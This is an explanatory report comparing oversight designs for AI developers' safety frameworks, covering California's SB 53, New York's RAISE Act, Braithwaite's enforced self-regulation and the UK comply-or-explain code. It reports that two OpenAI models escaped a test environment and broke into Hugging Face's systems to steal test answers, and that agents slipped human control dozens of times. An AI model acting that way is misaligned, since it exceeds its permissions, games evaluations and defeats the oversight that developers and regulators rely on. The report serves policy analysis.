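# Between Regulator Approval and Self-Certified Publication: Intermediate Designs for Overseeing AI Safety Frameworks

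## Safety frameworks, the two extremes, and what separates the designs between them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, measure and reduce severe risks from its own models. Severe risks are those on the scale of a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on these documents in their own rules.

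Governments therefore have to decide what standing to give safety rules that the regulated companies wrote for themselves. They could leave the matter with the developer, who publishes the framework and vouches for it. They could have a regulator approve each framework before it counts. In practice they have mostly picked something in between, and the main legal texts are these:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, makes the largest developers publish a framework, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.
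- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach.
- Illinois has also followed California, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes.
- The EU AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them.
- A US executive order of June 2026 calls for developers to give the federal government voluntary early access to their strongest models.

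### What a framework contains

OpenAI has two such documents. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the worst risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the legal document, serving as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework called for in the EU code. OpenAI (2026) released the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

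The legal document covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets thresholds, called tiers, for most of these risks. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives help that people could find in public sources, or assists attacks that use known methods. A Tier 2 model gives small groups a real boost, for example by automating a whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them with no human involved, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

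To place a model in a tier, OpenAI runs tests before release that stand in for the real capability. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a higher tier. Some tests can rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so the company also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, before making what it calls a holistic judgment. It treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompting may bring out more later. It also reports having treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

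The *Preparedness Framework* is less specific about safeguards. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it records why it considers each model's risk acceptable. But the framework doesn't quantify "acceptable" or assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. It is firmer on timing. A model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development.

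The last element is governance, meaning who decides. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The legal department oversees changes to the legal document, and material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the Irish subsidiary. The company publishes material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. It reviews at least once a year whether the document is still adequate. It may consult outside experts but doesn't promise to. Everyone who makes decisions in this process works for OpenAI or sits on one of its boards.

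The text of a framework can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and another model, Astra, looked likely to reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

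### The two extremes

Under self-certified publication, the developer publishes its framework and is the only judge of whether it is good enough and has been followed. Outsiders can only read and criticise it.

Under full approval, a developer can't proceed until a regulator agrees. The requirement can apply to the framework, which then has no legal effect until the regulator accepts it, or to the release of a model.

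The classic account of approval for company-written rules comes from the criminologist John Braithwaite, whose *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) set out a scheme for controlling corporate crime. He and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed it into part of a general theory of regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They distrusted both detailed government rules and companies that police themselves, and were looking for a way between the two.

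In their scheme, the government makes each company write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax, and the legislature sets minimum standards that the agency must respect. Citizens' groups can comment at this stage. The company then sets up an internal compliance group, which inspects the business and recommends discipline for people who break the rules. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors mainly check that the compliance group is independent and tough, but they also do some spot checks of the business itself. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them.

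Braithwaite argued that rules written to fit one company can be both simple and specific, which makes breaches easier to prove. In his accounting example, most countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, and a company on trial could always find an eminent accountant to swear that its accounts were fair. If the company had written its own accounting rules and an agency had ratified them, the court would only need to decide whether the company had followed them. He also argued that company rules can change faster. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, an agency may need years to write a rule that suits every industry, but each company could write its own at once, and the willing ones would be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. An agency could also accept one company's unusual solution without worrying about setting a precedent.

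He also thought insiders make better inspectors. At one Australian drug plant he visited, three inspectors from the parent company came twice a year without warning and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Much of his evidence consists of examples like this, from interviews with officials and more than 200 senior executives. The complete scheme did not exist anywhere, so he could point only to parts of it in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals.

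One drawback Braithwaite admitted is that an agency has to read and approve every company's rules. US mine safety officials, who already approved coal companies' plans for roof support, dust and ventilation, told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days once the system was established. About 90 percent of dust plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in. An innovative plan could take up to 30 person-days.

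Those figures give a rough sense of scale for AI, where twelve companies have frameworks. If each framework took as long to review as an innovative mine plan, all twelve would need 360 person-days, less than two years of one official's time. A serious review of an AI framework would surely take longer, but the number of documents would be less of a problem than in an industry with thousands of firms. The regulator would have more trouble hiring people who can tell a good cyber threshold from a bad one, and getting answers from them as fast as developers release models.

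Approval also takes time, especially when outsiders take part. Braithwaite cites 1973 figures showing that the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an objector had full standing. An approval does not prove that the regulator looked carefully. Braithwaite expected regulators to approve common flight paths quickly and examine unusual ones with great care. He held the failure to take that care partly responsible for the crash of a DC-10 on Mount Erebus in Antarctica.

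Enforced self-regulation is also open to evasion. Company lawyers will spend more hours on the rules than any official can, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected many companies to slip in provisions whose effect the agency would miss. They wrote that there "can be no satisfactory answer" to this objection, except that companies find loopholes in every system of control. They also conceded that agencies and companies might reach cosy arrangements, so they wanted some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust, to be national and non-negotiable. They accepted that no arrangement could fully guarantee a compliance group's independence. They concluded that enforced self-regulation is no panacea and should be combined with other methods.

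The scheme that Ayres and Braithwaite called a middle path is at the strict end of the range for AI, because the state laws already leave developers to write their own frameworks and approval is about the most that a regulator could add. Their book also describes a weaker design, used in US rules on oil spills. A company wrote its own prevention plan and a professional engineer certified it. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only if oil spilled, but a company that departed from its plan faced penalties of $5,000 a day.

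### Adequacy and adherence

A framework can fail on adequacy, meaning that it would not keep risk acceptably low even if followed, or on adherence, meaning that the developer does not follow it.

A court case in Ayres and Braithwaite shows the difference between adhering to commitments and achieving their purpose. Chrysler held a certificate that allowed it to sell cars built to the specifications in its application, but it departed from some of them. It argued that the cars still met federal emissions limits. The court nevertheless upheld the penalties for departing from the specifications.

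Checking whether a developer adhered to its framework mostly requires access to records showing whether it ran the tests it promised and whether the right people saw the results. Judging whether the framework is adequate requires a view about what models can do and how much risk is tolerable, and such views quickly become outdated. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, remarked that the Critical threshold for cyber "sounds extremely high". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met that threshold. Even so, the threshold may have been too high to be safe.

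### Telling the designs apart

Three measures are useful for comparing any design with full approval. Scrutiny is how closely someone outside the firm examines the framework and the evidence behind it. Leverage is the regulator's means of getting a framework or a release changed. Workload is the staff time, skill and speed the regulator needs to carry out the design.

A regulator's ability to evaluate a company's safety work and its power to act on what it finds can vary independently. A regulator might read every test result and have no power to act on any of them. Or it might have a veto but nobody qualified to read the file, so its approvals would mean very little. Leverage can also work without being used. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency with severe sanctions in reserve can rely on persuasion, because companies would rather fix a problem early than face those sanctions.

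How much of each a design produces depends largely on its answers to five questions. The two extremes answer them like this:

| Question | Self-certified publication | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the required content? | The developer | The legislature or regulator sets minimum standards, and the developer writes the rest |
| Who sees the document? | Anyone, in the version that the developer publishes | The regulator sees all of it; the public may see some |
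| Who judges adequacy? | The developer | The regulator |
| What happens on silence? | The developer proceeds | The developer waits |
| What follows a bad judgment? | Criticism | The framework has no effect, or the model stays unreleased, until the developer fixes the problem |

The designs in between combine these answers. A law can specify what a framework must cover but let the developer judge whether it is any good. A regulator can see the full text, including parts the developer would redact for the public, but have no right to object to it.

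The default on silence, meaning whether a developer may proceed when the regulator says nothing, deserves more attention than it usually gets. A regulator with a small staff will often say nothing, whether or not it has concerns. Understaffing therefore favours the developer if silence lets it proceed, but if silence means waiting, it delays models that nobody has any reason to stop.

### A developer with a threshold that no model will reach

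Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all of these laws publishes a clearly written framework with thresholds, tests, safeguards and governance. Its only threshold for cyber offence is a model taking control of the power grids of ten countries within one day and without human help. The developer promises special safeguards only once a model crosses this threshold, and none of its models ever will.

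The fictional developer's newest model can, however, automate complete attacks on ordinary, reasonably well-defended companies. OpenAI would put such a model in Tier 2. The developer runs every test in its framework and reports the results honestly. In the tests, the model fails to take over ten power grids, so the board gives the sign-off that the framework requires. The company then announces that it will release the model in two weeks, with no special safeguards against cyber misuse.

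Adherence is perfect here. The framework is nonetheless inadequate, since following it to the letter puts a dangerous tool on the open market.

Self-certified publication allows the release. Anyone can read the threshold, and a security researcher will probably notice it and criticize it publicly. The developer might be embarrassed enough to change course, but nobody can force it to, and two weeks is not long for public pressure to build. A rule against false statements wouldn't help, because everything the developer has said is true. Nor would a rule that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, like the one applied to Chrysler, because this developer has followed its framework.

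A competent regulator with full approval power would reject the framework. Its staff would ask what a model just below the threshold could do and see that it could do a great deal of damage. If the release itself needed approval, they could also look at this model's test results. The two-week plan would put no pressure on them, since the developer has to wait for an answer however long it takes.

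That argument depends heavily on the word "competent". Any official would catch a threshold as absurd as ten power grids. A real developer could get the same result less visibly by pairing a sensible-sounding threshold with a test so demanding that no model ever passes, or by testing the model without the tools that attackers would give it. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to slip this kind of provision past an agency.

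A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and reject thresholds simply because they are high. OpenAI's Critical threshold is high, but the *Preparedness Framework* also has a lower threshold that already holds back deployment until safeguards are in place. The fictional developer has no lower threshold, and the regulator needs to find that gap. While the regulator looks for it, a developer with a sound framework and the same release date also has to wait.

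## Minimum contents set by statute

The smallest step up from self-certified publication is a law that lists the topics a framework must cover. The developer still decides what to write about each topic, and no official approves the result. But every developer subject to the law must publish something on every topic, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own published rules.

California's SB 53 has set minimum contents for safety frameworks since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for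 managing "catastrophic risk".

The Act defines that term narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

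### The ten topics in SB 53

The framework must describe how the developer approaches each of these:

1. **Standards.** Building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework.
2. **Thresholds.** Defining the capabilities at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has them. Several tiers are optional.
3. **Safeguards.** Applying mitigations based on the results of those tests.
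4. **Release decisions.** Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
5. **Outside assessors.** Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. **Updates.** Revising the framework, including what triggers a revision and how the developer decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report.
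7. **Security.** Protecting the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.
8. **Incidents.** Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. **Governance.** Making sure that people inside the company carry all this out.
10. **Internal use.** Managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

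In the Act's findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that some companies reported too little or inconsistently. The list therefore requires the most change from the companies that had written least. xAI's first draft framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. A draft like that would probably not meet the list's requirements now.

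A company that already has a full framework can easily satisfy the list. Topic 4 contains the word "adequacy", but the developer decides what is adequate. Topic 5 doesn't require anyone to hire an outside assessor, and a developer that seldom uses outside assessors could presumably satisfy it by saying so. OpenAI's legal document leaves the company the same discretion.

### Changes, false statements and penalties

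A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The 30 days appear to run from the change itself, so a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser text, and publish the new text and justification afterwards.

The developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may publish the report on the day of release. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what kind of material it has removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The Act gives officials no routine right to read that version.

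The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover a company's failure to follow its framework, even if the company acted in good faith.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue floor, the maximum is less than a day's revenue. The Act doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month is one violation or thirty. Its penalty section also doesn't provide for a court order to stop a release or rewrite a framework.

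The state has very little work to do until someone suspects a breach, because no agency has to read the frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of internal-use risks. Otherwise, officials mostly depend on outsiders to compare a company's documents with its conduct and on employees to report what they have seen. The Act protects employees responsible for managing these risks from retaliation if they report a violation.

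### New York's version

New York copied the ten topics almost word for word when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster treats the two states' required frameworks as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The wording differs slightly, though. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the topics, while New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them.

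California's legislators had considered stronger wording of this kind. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators removed that phrase before the bill passed, along with a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A company that writes two vague sentences about its thresholds would find them harder to defend in New York than in California.

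Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The contents the Act lists for that statement are the company's identity, owners and contacts, and include nothing about safety. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, administers these rules, and large developers share the cost of running it.

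The amendment gives that office rulemaking authority, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This may matter more than any of these differences. No California agency has similar authority over the content of frameworks. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, and its Office of Emergency Services can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but only a new law can add an eleventh topic or tighten an existing one.

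In New York, a rule under the RAISE Act could plausibly define "in detail". The office might require a developer to name the test behind each threshold and the score that counts as crossing it. The office would have a weaker legal case for setting the threshold itself, because the Act requires a description and developers would argue that the office had gone beyond that. The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so there is no enforcement record to settle the limits of the office's power.

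### Describing an approach and having an adequate one

Earlier versions of both laws went further. SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, California senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's legislature passed the original RAISE text, which had a similar ban, then repealed and replaced it with the March 2026 amendment.

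Suppose a model helps to shut down hospitals across a state. Under the standard in SB 1047, a court could have considered whether releasing the model was unreasonably risky given its test results and safeguards. Under SB 53, the court would consider whether the developer described its approach truthfully and followed it. If so, the developer has met its duties under the framework provisions, however bad the approach was. Legislators wrote in the findings that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care, but the Act doesn't impose a duty to take it.

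A ban on unreasonable risk covers inadequate frameworks that would satisfy a duty to describe, but it is harder to enforce. Prosecutors would need experts to testify that the risk was unreasonable, and the developer would find experts to testify that it wasn't. Braithwaite's example of "true and fair" accounts had the same weakness. Developers would also have to guess in advance where a court would draw the line.

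SB 53 avoids that argument by holding each company to its own framework. Before the Act, a company that broke its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. The Act now requires the company to "comply with" its framework, and the penalty section lists failure to do so as a separate violation. If a company promises to hold back any model that scores above 50 percent on some test, California can enforce that limit even though the legislature never chose the test or the number.

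### Alleged breaches since January 2026

The first public allegation of a violation came about a month after the Act took effect. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links High cyber capability to safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

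OpenAI denied violating California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were only meant for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI's tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

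Braithwaite hoped that company-written rules would make breaches easier to prove, but this depended on an agency that could return vague rules for revision. No one does this under SB 53, so an unclear sentence can stay in a framework until the company needs to rely on its ambiguity. OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release, which the Act allows.

Numerical limits leave less room for dispute over compliance. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK test. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. If SB 53 had been in force then, the Attorney General would have had a much simpler case against xAI than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

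A dispute with Google shows why topic 6, on updates, matters. In February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google answered that those of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had run additional ones, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Even if that suspicion is wrong, the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and outsiders can only infer whether it decided honestly.

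In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. Pho reports that state officials concluded the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Their conclusion is understandable, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category, for models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

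The critics then turned to the *Preparedness Framework*, in which OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached that level. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, admitted that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough.

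*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI urged California to tighten the law by requiring stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, pointed out that such rules could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors, though he thought they might be needed anyway. Topic 10 requires little by comparison, since a developer must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but the Act doesn't prescribe any monitoring.

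California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

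The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how well it contained its models. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations closely resemble the conduct that SB 53 forbids, but the caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Those older laws probably appealed to the state partly because they let a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so complying with it would not protect OpenAI from the suit.

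The complaint also suggests how hard it is to check adherence from outside. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, even an Attorney General with subpoena powers, investigating a well-publicised incident, struggled to get the records that would show whether the company had followed its own rules.

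### Whether required plans change behaviour

Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. This is the reading of The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules and isn't neutral. But a company's lawyers would be expected to advise promising less in the enforceable document, and OpenAI also now has one document for the law and another for its fuller approach.

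The split makes it harder to tell which promises are legally binding. In February, before OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Nolan reported the commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* as legally binding in California. In July, after the new document appeared, Nolan called the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. An Attorney General could argue that a detailed "voluntary" policy fits this definition. If that argument fails, a company can keep its demanding promises outside the Act by putting them in the voluntary document.

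Pollution control offers more encouraging evidence. During the 1990s, 14 US states made factories review their production processes and write their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic risks. As in SB 53, the state didn't dictate what the plan should achieve or how. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at other plants. Plants under the laws cut their total pounds of toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs, also found strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution.

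Comparing changes over time is sensible, since a state's factories may have been dirtier to begin with, but it can't entirely rule out that states with planning laws were also pressing their factories in other ways. The bigger doubt is whether the result carries over to AI. A factory that looks closely at its chemicals for the first time may find waste that is cheap to eliminate, and may even save money. The leading AI developers had been writing frameworks for years before SB 53, so they had less to discover, and their safeguards are expensive. In its August post, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said better security for training and testing came at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

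Regulators could also measure what the factories released. The risk that a model poses has no comparable measure, so it is difficult to know whether a required framework has reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, found the effectiveness of company frameworks uncertain and outside assessments of compliance still limited.

### The ten-grid threshold under these laws

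The fictional developer from the previous section can satisfy SB 53 without changing its plans. Its single ten-grid threshold covers topic 2, because the statute doesn't require more than one tier. Its promise of safeguards above that threshold covers topic 3, and the board's sign-off covers topic 4. It can cover the other seven topics with ordinary, competent procedures. It can then follow the framework exactly and still release a model that automates whole attacks on ordinary companies.

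It may even argue that this model poses no catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. A criminal who picks the targets and launches the attacks is arguably providing human oversight. Twenty-five separate attacks costing $50 million each total more than $1 billion, but they are not a single incident.

The rule on misleading statements could apply to this developer if it announced that its framework kept catastrophic cyber risk low. The Attorney General could challenge the statement, and the company would have to defend it as both reasonable and sincere, which would be difficult with a threshold of ten power grids. A company that publishes the threshold without offering any reassurance avoids this problem.

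Required publication makes the threshold easy to find and compare with those of other companies, so anyone can see the gap between it and OpenAI's Tier 2. But the transparency report, which contains the test results, need not appear before the day of release, when the model is already available to attackers.

New York's office could add something by using its rulemaking power well. For instance, it could require every developer to explain what a model just below each threshold could do. The developer would then have to admit in writing that such a model could attack ordinary companies unaided, or risk a penalty for a false statement. The office still couldn't reject the threshold, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for its response before releasing the model.

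Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests that regulators could also use general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, which don't depend on what a developer wrote in its framework. He filed it four months after the attack on Hugging Face, but the fictional developer is releasing its model in two weeks.

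## Comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, someone outside the company writes a standard, and the company may depart from it by saying publicly where and why. A standard for AI developers could, for example, call for special safeguards on any model that can automate a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended company. A developer that preferred a higher threshold could use one, but its framework would have to state the departure and explain it.

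Under comply or explain, the rule sets a default threshold, and a developer that departs from it still obeys the rule if it discloses the departure and gives its reasons. A binding rule would set the same threshold but allow no departure, however good the developer's reasons were. The California and New York laws require a developer to describe its thresholds but don't set a default.

### The Cadbury Report and the UK code

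The design comes from British rules on how boards run companies listed on the stock exchange. In 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury because they worried about low confidence in company accounts and auditors. Its report, now known as the Cadbury Report (Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance, 1992), included a short Code of Best Practice. Among other things, the Code recommended that boards have at least three non-executive directors, who have no management job in the company.

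The Stock Exchange then required listed UK companies to state in their annual reports whether they complied with the Code and to give reasons where they didn't. The committee wanted auditors to check these statements, but only on points they could verify objectively. The Exchange could publicly censure a company that ignored this requirement.

The committee preferred this approach to a statute because it feared that boards would follow the letter of the law and ignore its spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies didn't cooperate with the voluntary code.

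Investors took the statements seriously at first. In April 1994 an association of investment managers told its members, in a letter headed *Cadbury Code* (1994), that it was reviewing the statements of the 500 largest companies and would report to members every two months. *A Review of Compliance with Cadbury* found very high adherence, which Cadbury attributed partly to the disclosure rule.

The FRC now maintains the Code's successor, the UK Corporate Governance Code. It has broad principles that every company must apply and more specific provisions that companies may depart from if they explain why. For instance, one provision limits a chair to nine years on the board. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) also requires a company that departs from the Code to say when it expects to comply.

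Investors and their advisers are supposed to judge the explanations. The FRC says they may challenge unconvincing ones but must not evaluate any explanation mechanistically. The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year and criticises weak reporting in general terms, but leaves each company's investors to judge that company.

### How well companies explained themselves

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) used the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 to check compliance with eight provisions of the Code then in force. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7 percent to 91.4 percent. Some of the largest increases came where the Code went further than Cadbury. For example, the share of companies that limited directors' contracts to a year rose from 35 to 80 percent. All the companies were under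 the same Code, so the study can't show how many would have changed anyway, but this pattern suggests that the Code had some effect.

The explanations were much less impressive. The researchers called an explanation specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's own circumstances. This was a lenient test, because they didn't ask whether the reasons made business sense. Even so, for a typical provision, about two departures in ten had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and only two had a specific one.

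Two companies without a senior independent director show the difference. Reuters said in 1999 that the appointment was "unnecessary at present". BBA, an engineering and aviation group, said that three new non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle before making the appointment.

Companies that gave poor explanations seldom improved them, and usually repeated them every year until they switched to full compliance. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues concluded that any pressure from shareholders was to comply, and that shareholders paid little attention to companies' reasons for not complying.

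Share returns also suggest that investors were not using the explanations to pick shares. Companies that complied, or explained their departures specifically, returned about 5 percent a year more than companies that departed with a vague explanation or none. Adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value widened the gap to over 12 percent. If investors had been using the explanations, prices should have closed most of that gap. But the adjustments left out momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which may account for part of it.

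The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained the departures badly or not at all. It had no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently didn't object while the business did well. Then Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued its first profit warning. Three more followed, and shareholders began to press for changes. The company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and had five by September.

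MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, looked at companies in the FTSE 100 index of the largest listed UK companies that had departed from the Code year after year. They found an apparent link between a company's share price performance and its investors' tolerance of departures. Investors seemed to rely on the share price instead of the harder work of comparing the company's arrangements with the Code's. The link doesn't prove that investors were careless, since a company can do well because its unusual arrangements suit it. MacNeil and Li still concluded that people overstated the benefits of the Code's flexibility, and that company law could absorb it.

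More recent reviews find some of the same problems. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that, in samples of about 100 companies, the number disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 25 in 2025. Part of the fall probably came from a single provision on executive pensions, which used to attract many explanations but attracted only three in 2025. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that 39 of 100 companies disclosed a departure in the first review under the 2024 Code. The FRC welcomed this as a sign that companies were using the Code's flexibility, but still found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

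Some companies avoid explanations altogether. The FRC's March 2026 guidance, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting*, reported that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from at least one provision.

Companies may have reason to think that honesty will hurt them. *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting*, from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, notes that some companies feared shareholders would vote against them if they explained a departure. *From principles to prosperity*, an Institute of Directors article by a former supporter of the system, blames the growth of index funds, which hold shares in thousands of companies and have few people to discuss governance with any of them.

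### AI rules that use part of the design

The first topic on SB 53's list, building existing standards into the framework, resembles comply or explain, but the Act doesn't name a standard to follow. A developer can list the standards it uses without mentioning any it rejected.

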